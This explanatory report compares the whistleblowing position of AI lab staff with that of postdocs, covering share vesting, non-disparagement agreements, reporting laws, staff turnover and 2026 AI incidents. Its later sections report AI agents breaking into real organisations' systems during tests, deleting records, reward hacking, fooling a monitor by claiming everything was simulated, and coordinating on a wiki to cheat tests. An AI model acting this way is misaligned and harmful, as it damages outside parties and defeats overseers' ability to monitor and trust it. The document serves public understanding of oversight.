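AI labs also compete hard for staff. After Meta set out to recruit OpenAI's employees in 2025, OpenAI paid some of its top researchers and engineers one-time bonuses, a few of them worth millions of dollars (HR Grapevine, 2025). New graduates have less bargaining power, but junior staff move between labs too. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 (Reporter.gr, *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*). Few postdocs could change employers so easily without their PI's help.

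A manager at an AI lab can write a poor performance review, take someone off a project or cut their computing time. But the employee's salary does not come from a grant the manager won, and the employee can often transfer to another team. References also usually matter less, because technology companies rely heavily on their own interviews and technical tests. The field is small, though, and a reputation for being difficult could follow someone to other labs.

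Foreign employees of AI labs who lose their job while on an H-1B or O-1 visa have 60 days to find a new one, as their counterparts at universities do, but more employers want their skills.

Secrecy is the main disadvantage AI lab staff have compared with postdocs. A postdoc can usually describe an unsafe experiment to a friend in another department, but an AI lab researcher who describes an unreleased model to an outsider may break a confidentiality agreement. This makes it harder for the researcher to get independent advice before deciding whether to object.

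### Fellows, interns and contractors

Terms vary between companies, but the usual differences are these.

| Position | Usual terms | What a dispute can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Open-ended job with a salary and shares | The job and any unvested shares |
| Fellow or resident | A few months to a year, on a stipend or salary | A permanent job offer and the mentor's reference |
| Intern | A summer or a term, often during a degree | An offer to return and a reference |
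| Contractor | Paid through another company or by the task | The next contract |

A fellow or resident often works with one mentor, who sees nearly all of their work and whose opinion may decide whether the company hires them. A postdoc depends on a PI in much the same way, but for years rather than months. A fellow also has little time to learn whom to tell about a problem, and a strong reason not to seem troublesome before the company decides.

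Interns have less to lose because most of them have a university to return to, and a doctoral student may come back with a reference from someone other than the PI.

Contractors may test models for harmful behaviour or rate the models' answers, so they can notice problems early. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), they should take a concern about misconduct to their own employer first, unless it involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency. That employer wants to keep OpenAI as a client. If OpenAI asks for someone else next time, the contractor loses the work without being dismissed, like a postdoc whose contract runs out.

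### What unvested shares do

Vesting is the schedule on which an employee comes to own shares promised as pay. Suppose that a researcher joins an AI lab with a grant of shares worth $2 million, which vests evenly over four years. If she leaves early, she forfeits

F = G × (1 − t/T)

where G is the value of the grant, t is the time she has worked and T is the vesting period. After 18 of the 48 months she owns $750,000 in shares and forfeits $1.25 million, or about twenty years of a median postdoc's pay.

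She forfeits the same amount whether she resigns on principle, leaves for a better offer or loses her job for objecting. If she thinks an objection carries a 2% risk of dismissal, her expected loss is $25,000 in shares, which can weigh on her decision even if nobody threatens her.

Her loss may be smaller, because a new employer will probably offer shares too. If it granted her $1.5 million on the same terms, she would earn about $940,000 in shares over the 30 months left on the old schedule, and would be about $310,000 worse off.

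It may also be much larger if the company has grown. Anthropic bought back staff shares in 2025 at a company valuation of $61.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. By February 2026 it was planning another sale at $350 billion or more, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). If the share price had risen in proportion, shares worth $1.25 million at the first valuation would have been worth about $7.1 million at the second. A rival that matched the original $2 million would replace less than a third of that.

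Vested shares in a private company are also hard to sell. Anthropic's 2025 buyback was open only to current and former staff with at least two years' service. Each could sell up to a fifth of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million. Our researcher, with 18 months' service, would not have qualified.

A postdoc who falls out with a PI after 18 months forfeits no shares, but a lukewarm letter from that PI may keep the postdoc from getting a faculty job, and no rival employer can make up for that. The postdoc may have to leave academic science altogether and may never find out why. An AI researcher who falls out with her employer loses more money, but she can find the amount in her contract, keeps what has vested and can continue working in the same field.

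### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

Until 2024, staff who left OpenAI could lose shares that had already vested. According to The Information, it emerged in May of that year that departing employees had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, to keep them. Forfeiting unvested shares means giving up future pay, but OpenAI's terms also put past pay at risk, so leaving did not free staff to criticise the company.

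A month earlier, OpenAI had opened an anonymous reporting line for employees, described on its *Raising Concerns Policy* page. A company can therefore let employees report concerns internally and still penalise people for criticising it to outsiders.

In June 2024, current and former AI lab staff published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". They argued that whistleblower laws were insufficient because the laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were unregulated. Some signatories feared retaliation, according to The Verge Today.

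The next month, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements could penalise staff for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them waive their right to whistleblower awards (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Whistleblowers*). OpenAI has since dropped the policy on vested shares.

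Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements, some of them confidential. McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote that the company had never tied them to vested shares. He said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns.

### Vesting and non-disparagement terms now

Competition for staff has since made vesting terms more generous. Technology companies traditionally use a "cliff", an initial period during which no shares vest, so anyone who leaves before it ends gets none. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), OpenAI cut its cliff from 12 months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a similar change. The "vesting period" in the headline refers only to the cliff, and shares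 still vest over time.

The change matters most to new staff. Without a cliff, a person dismissed after 11 months would keep about $458,000 of the $2 million grant in the example, but with a 12-month cliff they would get none of it. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI wanted new employees to take risks without worrying about losing their jobs before they got any shares. The company presumably had bold research in mind, but new employees also take a risk when they raise an awkward objection in their first few months.

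| Company | Wait before any shares vest | Non-disparagement terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None since December 2025 | No longer a condition of keeping vested shares |
| Anthropic | Six months | Never tied to vested shares, and not enforced against people who raise safety concerns, according to McCandlish |
| Google DeepMind, Britain | Shares in its parent company trade publicly | Lifetime ban in some existing contracts, but no ban after leaving for new hires |
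| xAI | Shortened in 2025 | – |

The British ban became public on 21 October 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned from Google DeepMind over its military work, told the BBC that she was barred from criticising Google for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also resigned, published the clause the same day. He said he had raised it in a formal disclosure in September and nothing had changed.

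Nine days after the story broke, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that on 3 November Google said it had removed the post-employment restriction from new contracts, but did not say whether it would amend old ones. British law already voids such a clause where it would prevent a legally protected disclosure. One current employee thought the ban was probably unenforceable but would intimidate people anyway. That seems right, since a 25-year-old researcher is unlikely to hire a lawyer to check whether the ban is enforceable.

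### Leaving is not the same as objecting and staying

A researcher who leaves a lab stops contributing to work they think is dangerous, but the work usually continues. They also lose access to the evidence and to the meetings where they could have objected. The people who remain may be those who worried least or had the most unvested shares.

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 shows how free some junior staff are to leave. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning. He had worked there for four months, and his first shares would have vested after six. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which made leaving easier to afford. His public warning that AI could wipe out humanity drew more than 115 million views, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

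But Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He objected to the whole industry's race to build AI systems that can improve themselves, which no manager could have fixed. His case is therefore weak evidence of what happens to an employee who reports a particular failed test.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He stayed at Anthropic, which is good evidence that a senior safety researcher there can criticise the company in public. A first-year engineer might also be able to do so without repercussions, but would have less reason to feel sure.

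The following month, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, which made the risk look greater. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face. The three allege that OpenAI used a pretext to punish them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

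OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information. The company described a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had disclosed, and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the evidence from the investigation.

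The three warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because a junior researcher who works with outside evaluators has to guess how much they can share, and has now seen three people lose their jobs in a dispute over that question.

Being able to leave can still make it easier to object. An employee with another offer can refuse to work on something, and the company has a reason to listen if it fears losing more people. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* argues that labs respond to criticism partly because they worry about keeping and hiring staff. That worry protects a scarce specialist better than a resident hoping to be hired.

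### What staff said publicly in 2026

Other departures in 2026 also involved public criticism. In February, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and argued in The New York Times that advertising in ChatGPT could push the company to manipulate its users. The same week, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. Sharma headed safeguards research there, so he was not a junior employee.

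The largest collective action was "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development, should that become necessary. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter (Allwork.Space, *More than 1100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort*, 2026). More than 1,100 employees had signed at first, and more than 1,200 by the next day. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), published that day, notes that the letter did not ask any company to slow down yet.

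There appears to be no published count of how many signatories were junior. Press reports named mostly senior people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on prominent staff. He also quoted Andrew Trask's comparison of the number of signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn.

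| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic doesn't have 546 executives, so many of the signatories must have been ordinary employees, though not necessarily recent graduates.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so signing it took little courage at either company. A new employee whose chief executive had signed might even have felt some pressure to do the same. The letter is good evidence that many staff worry about the speed of AI development, but not that they would feel safe opposing their own employer.

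An earlier letter was a better test of this. In 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees called for limits on military uses of AI while both companies were reportedly negotiating an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* says the letter was meant to let employees of rival companies know each other's positions. Having many signatures also makes it harder to single anyone out, and a resident with a doubt about one experiment can't arrange that protection.

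### Internal reporting policies

At the end of 2025 most AI labs had limited internal arrangements for whistleblowing. *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, scored eight AI companies. All eight got zero for comprehensive staff training and for independent certification of their reporting systems. Only three scored above zero for provisions specific to AI safety.

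OpenAI's policy, revised in January 2026, bans retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith. It covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. But OpenAI handles two kinds of concern differently.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Fraud, harassment, deliberately breaking an AI safety policy | Weak safeguards, gaps in testing, failure to follow OpenAI's own safety framework |
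| Who handles it | An investigation team | The compliance team, with subject experts |
| Question to answer | Did someone break the law or a policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
| Formal investigation | Yes, for credible allegations | No |
| Promised timing | Acknowledgement within two working days and an update within 30 days | Notice when the review ends |

This distinction is defensible because experts can reasonably disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release. But the compliance team could close a matter because the right managers had considered it, even if those managers were wrong. In the Hawaii laboratory, such a review might have found that the PI knew about the electric shocks and had made a decision.

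OpenAI's ban on retaliation covers subtle forms, such as isolating someone, but not "honest feedback or performance management". A company has to be able to tell people their work is poor, but a bad review after reporting a concern is as hard for an employee to challenge as a lukewarm recommendation letter is for a postdoc.

Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), but has since published one. The policy covers suspected failures to follow the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's commitments on managing dangerous capabilities. Other misconduct falls under separate policies that were not public at the time, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit.

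A company's own policy may not give staff a right they can enforce in court. American technology firms typically employ people "at will", meaning either side can end the job at any time for any lawful reason, and AIWI warns that such contracts usually preserve this discretion. AIWI also cites research by Kohn and others in which more than 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. This doesn't prove that internal reports are riskier, because the risk also depends on what share of all whistleblowers report internally. If that share were 95%, for example, a figure of 90% would mean that internal reporters face retaliation only about half as often as the rest.

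### Who has legal protection, and for what?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written for AI lab staff. Its special protection covers California-based employees responsible for assessing or managing risk (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). They can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, such as a model that helps make biological weapons or escapes its developer's control, even if nobody has broken a law. This partly answers the complaint in the "Right to Warn" letter.

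Other California employees have to rely on an older law, Labor Code section 1102.5, which protects reports of legal violations. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) points out that the law also forbids company policies that prevent whistleblowing. SB 53 makes this law more useful because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows them to be fined for not following it.

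Suppose a junior engineer in San Francisco who prepares training data learns that her company skipped a test before releasing a model. If the company's published framework required the test, the older law protects her when she reports this to her manager or the state attorney general. If the framework didn't mention the test, she probably has no protection under either law, though a colleague on the risk team might. Protection at California's AI labs can therefore depend on an employee's job description, much as a university student's protection can depend on which budget pays the stipend.

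| Rule | Who it protects | Which concerns qualify | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | California-based employees responsible for assessing or managing risk | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | In force |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | All California-based employees | A breach of federal, state or local law, including SB 53 | In force |
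| New York's RAISE Act | Seems to leave retaliation to the state's general whistleblower law, which covers current and former employees and some contractors | Under the general law, a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | RAISE starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law on AI, or failure to respond to a specific danger | Pending in Congress |
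| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Employees, former employees, applicants, contractors and trainees, among others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Britain's Employment Rights Act | Workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health or safety, where disclosure is in the public interest | In force |

California's special protection excludes contractors and covers fellows only if they count as employees and work on risk. The European rules are much broader because they explicitly include trainees and contractors. But a fellow in San Francisco can't use them just because the company also has an office in Dublin.

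OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but not Meta, have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which adds a promise not to retaliate against people who take information about serious risks to the authorities. Kodama and Chen list negative evaluations among the forms of retaliation the code forbids.

All these rules also limit whom a person can tell. California protects disclosures to managers, certain colleagues and public authorities, but not to journalists or independent evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that OpenAI allowed to examine records of the Hugging Face attack. EU law protects public disclosures only in limited circumstances, such as when an internal or official report has failed or the danger is imminent.

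The federal bill would extend protection across the United States. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Staff who think a company has misled investors can already report it to the SEC. Those whose tips succeed can receive 10–30% of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million, but the SEC awarded only $60 million in total in fiscal 2025, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026).

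Congress could also weaken the state laws. Wiblin reports that Anthropic has been promoting a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. Even if the state whistleblower clauses survived, staff might then have fewer breaches to report.

### Do staff know and trust these channels?

Nobody appears to have published a survey that answers this. AIWI and Coventry University have invited employees of six companies (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta) to say anonymously what would stop them from speaking up and which channels for doing so they know about. AIWI promises a report, but no results or sample size seem to be public yet.

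The survey's results will be hard to interpret when they appear. Every question is optional, including the one about which company a person works for, which makes it safer to take part but harder to know whom the answers represent. People who already distrust their employer may also be more eager to respond. AIWI plans to screen out impostors with questions that only insiders could answer.

The best evidence so far comes from interviews with current and former insiders, described in *Call on AI companies*. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One said that even asking about the procedure felt uncomfortable. Another expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal, which is very close to what postdocs fear from a PI. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower group may be unusually worried, so these interviews can't show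 how common such views are.

AIWI has also reviewed six cases in which the whistleblower's name is public. In each case, the whistleblower had tried internal channels before going outside the company, and the company eventually changed something. However, whistleblowers whose complaints led nowhere are less likely to become well known, and people whose managers fixed the problem at once had no reason to go public.

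## What does turnover cost AI labs, and who bears the harm of their mistakes?

AI lab staff can leave a bad employer more easily than postdocs can leave a bad supervisor, but those who leave may take useful knowledge with them. How much a lab loses depends on how long people stay, how much of their work they record and whether anyone reads the records. An AI lab's mistakes tend to harm people outside the lab, who usually can't anticipate them.

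### How long people stay

The leading AI labs don't seem to publish how long their staff stay, so the best estimates come from investors and recruiters. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, used online career profiles for its 2025 *State of Talent Report* to estimate the share of new hires still at each company after two years. It was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. About 61% of postdocs at UCSF stay two years, so OpenAI's staff apparently left nearly as fast as those postdocs, and Anthropic's left more slowly.

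These estimates are rough, and they predate Meta's recruiting drive of summer 2025 and the events of 2026. They don't separate safety researchers from other staff, or resignations from dismissals, and people can be slow to update their profiles after leaving a job. Anthropic was also much smaller when the people counted in its 80% figure joined, and its early staff had unusually valuable shares as a reason to stay.

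Growth may matter more than departures. If a company multiplies its staff by g in a year and nobody leaves, the share of staff with less than a year's service is

1 − 1/g

When an AI company doubles in size in a year, 50% of its staff are newcomers, compared with 20% in a university group of constant size whose members each stay five years. Many of the company's recruits have worked on AI elsewhere, but they still have to learn how their new employer sets up its tests.

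### Departures from safety teams

The evidence on turnover in safety teams is limited to individual cases, and the best known are from OpenAI in 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the two leaders of its Superalignment team, resigned that May. OpenAI had set up the team less than a year earlier to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also resigned over safety, told Fortune that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the risks of very advanced AI had left. His figure is an informed estimate by a critic of the company.

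OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its remaining members to other groups. In October 2024 it closed another team, which advised on how ready the company and the world were for advanced AI, and in February 2026 it disbanded a small mission alignment team. OpenAI continued to do safety research, and the members of a closed team didn't necessarily leave the company. The field lost less than OpenAI did, because Leike and several colleagues took up similar work at Anthropic, though they couldn't freely discuss OpenAI's unreleased models there.

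When OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October 2026, it may have lost knowledge of a particular failure, the Hugging Face attack, which two of them had helped investigate. OpenAI still has their written findings, but it can no longer easily ask them about any suspicions they left out of the report.

### What a lab can forget

Tacit knowledge in AI development includes knowing which odd behaviour to worry about. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" during tasks, although nobody had mentioned one. The notes were a sign of reward hacking, which means earning training rewards without doing the task properly, but a newcomer might have taken them for politeness. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier saved version, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*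 (2026).

Staff also need to know where a safeguard applies. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on contractors' conversations with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Staff may be able to tell from a setting in the code that a filter is off, but not whether someone chose to turn it off or forgot about it. If the person who wrote the setting has left, a colleague may be reluctant to change it.

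A third kind of knowledge concerns how a test is set up. Anthropic has an outside company, Irregular, build some of the exercises in which Claude tries to break into fictional computer systems. In several of these, the instructions said Claude had no internet access, but it did, and it broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about it until July. If that is right, the knowledge was not lost through staff leaving, because nobody had it. Better handovers inside Anthropic would not have helped, but checking the connection before each test would have.

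### What code and logs preserve

AI labs can reconstruct an accident far better than chemists can. Anthropic kept the full record of each test, including the model's written reasoning, so it could restart a model from a chosen point, change the evidence in front of it and see what it did next. Anthropic found that making it clearer that the systems were real did little to stop one model, Claude Mythos 5, until the evidence was unambiguous. After the Hawaii explosion, investigators had to test an identical tank and gauge and guess at much of what else had happened.

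Stored records also let a company look for accidents nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins. That search missed some records, and in August, staff gathering material for METR found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed these and found nothing else as serious.

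But logs don't prevent accidents if nobody reads them in time. A letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman who wants stricter regulation of AI companies, notes that Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter adds that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. According to The Record, Irregular argued that there was too much traffic to review by hand and that existing monitoring tools are poorly suited to such logs. Zack Korman, the head of another AI security company, called Irregular's account "full of excuses".

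The Texas Tech notebooks lacked dates and amounts, but even a complete record can be partly wrong and mislead the people who read it. Claude's written reasoning repeatedly stated that the real systems it attacked were part of the exercise, and in July Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked them because it believed this. After further experiments, Anthropic withdrew this conclusion and decided that the reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task. One of the company's newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

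Code preserves mistakes as well as precautions. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because such training could teach a model to hide what it is doing. The company traced the error to several misconfigurations and found other problems that came from "messy code accumulating over time". In April it froze changes for about a month to its training environments, the tasks on which models practise. It found faults in more than 10% of the environments in use and required each one it repaired to pass a new review. The environments now have to meet an agreed specification, much as Texas Tech's chemists later got a recorded limit on batch size.

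Turnover could plausibly make code messier, because people add to programs they didn't write and don't fully understand. Anthropic instead blames speed, saying it was producing new environments faster than its reviewers could vet them.

### When AI systems do more of the work

Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026 and "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision. The company used its own models to rate who led the work, and neither figure measures how well its staff understand the results.

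METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and found that people remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In informal polls and interviews, users of the most capable internal model said they thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but people are often poor judges of their own productivity. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

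*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) provides a little evidence on how using AI assistants affects learning. In its trial, 52 mostly junior programmers were asked to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who could not. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill most like noticing a hazard. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things learned more than those who had it write the code. However, the trial covered a single short task, and its participants weren't responsible for anything dangerous.

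AI may also change whom juniors ask for help. When Anthropic surveyed and interviewed its own engineers in 2025, some said colleagues now took questions to Claude first. One senior engineer regretted that juniors came to him less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. Juniors who are afraid of looking ignorant may well ask a machine more questions than they would ask a person. But senior engineers then hear fewer of those questions, and may not find out that several new people have misunderstood the same safeguard.

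Any effect of AI assistance on juniors' ability to notice hazards is conjecture. Someone who connects a test machine by hand may notice that it can reach the internet, while someone who delegates the job may see only a message that the set-up succeeded. But an AI system that checks every connection could just as easily catch what a tired engineer would miss. Reduced checking time is a more predictable problem. If a team produces 12 times as much work and spends the same number of hours checking it, each piece gets a twelfth of the time. Anthropic's reviewers fell behind in a similar way in the spring, although the company does not say that AI assistance was the reason.

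Self-reports are also a weak basis for judging when this becomes dangerous. METR, a non-profit, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

### Who was harmed in 2026

Laboratory accidents mainly injure the people doing the lab work. The AI incidents of 2026 harmed organisations that had no part in the tests, while the staff who ran the tests were unhurt.

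The most serious of the three incidents Anthropic reported in July affected a real company that shared its name with the test's fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data, and Anthropic later disclosed that the model had also deleted records. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations affected, and neither had noticed anything.

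On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs, but did not tell the Australian agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message the next day. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

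| Event | Who was harmed | Time before the institution responsible knew |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Tech, 2010 | The student handling the compound | None |
| University of Hawaii, 2016 | The postdoc filling the tank | None |
| Anthropic test, January 2026 | Outside organisations | About seven months |
| Earliest of the three Anthropic incidents reported in July, April 2026 | An outside organisation | About three months |
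| OpenAI agent, June 2026 | An Australian government agency | Up to 54 days |

None of the organisations reported a physical injury, and losing a database record is far less serious than losing an arm. But unlike an explosion, which everyone in the building hears, a break-in can go unnoticed for months by both the victim and the company that caused it. An AI lab therefore relies more on someone inside noticing and reporting the problem.

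### What the companies blame

In its July and August accounts, Anthropic blames the open internet connection, inadequate checks before and during the tests, its reliance on a single layer of defence, and the models' own behaviour, for which it could not find a single root cause in their training. It doesn't name turnover, inexperience or an ignored warning from staff as a cause in either account. The nearest thing to an ignored warning is that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated alerts about faulty training environments as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that imperfect quality control contributed to the incidents, but doesn't link any particular dismissed alert to them.

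OpenAI's late notice to Australia is a separate matter from the breach. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the delay to a parliamentary hearing by saying that people had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This sounds more like poor judgment about whom to tell than fear of telling anyone.

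The lack of any mention of staffing is only weak evidence that it played no part. Anthropic says it takes a "blameless" approach to reviewing failures, looking for faults in the system and not in individuals. This makes people more willing to admit mistakes, but a blameless report may also leave out, for example, that the engineer who set up a test had started the month before. Outsiders would need to interview staff to learn such details. Anthropic has agreed to let METR interview its staff for at least eight weeks, and those staff may share confidential information.

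OpenAI's outside review of the Hugging Face attack was narrower. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), three researchers spent a few days at the company's offices and looked at roughly one week of events. They probably had too little time to study how long staff had been in their jobs.

Nolan's article also describes the best-supported claim that a company pressured its staff. OpenAI's agents had used a little-visited German programming wiki for about two months to exchange tips on cheating in tests, making more than 15,000 edits. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about this for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which doesn't fully address the claim about executives. The dispute is about telling the public, and it doesn't show that an employee warned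 the company beforehand and was ignored.

### Distance from the harm

A student working beside a faulty pressure vessel has a selfish reason to report it, because it could injure them. An engineer at an AI lab who suspects that a test machine is connected to the internet will not be hurt if it is, so even a small risk of annoying a manager could outweigh what they personally gain by speaking up. The people at risk are strangers who may never find out what happened.

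Concern for those strangers can more than make up for this, provided that enough of them are at risk. In the invented example of the faulty equipment, a report saved each person 0.5 units of expected harm and cost the reporter 2. If the reporter is in no danger but n other people are, reporting is worthwhile when

a × n × 0.5 > 2

where a is how much the reporter cares about harm to a stranger compared with harm to themselves. With four strangers at risk, the reporter would have to care about each of them more than about themselves. With 1,000 at risk, caring 0.4% as much is enough. However, if each of the 1,000 would suffer only a thousandth of the harm, as might happen when a minor database leaks, the reporter would again need to care about each stranger more than about themselves. Distance should therefore discourage reports of small, scattered harms most and reports of possible catastrophes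 least.

People's concern probably doesn't grow in proportion to the number at risk, although the formula assumes it does. An engineer can picture a burned colleague much more easily than 1,000 people on a list. But many people join AI labs because they worry about what AI could do to the public, and more than 1,200 lab employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. The OpenAI employees who spoke to Reuters about the wiki had suffered no harm from it. They spoke anonymously, which suggests that they cared about the matter and also feared the consequences of speaking.

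Automatic alarms reduce the need for people to take risks by reporting problems. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. When an agent later broke into a New South Wales government system, OpenAI told the state within 48 hours.
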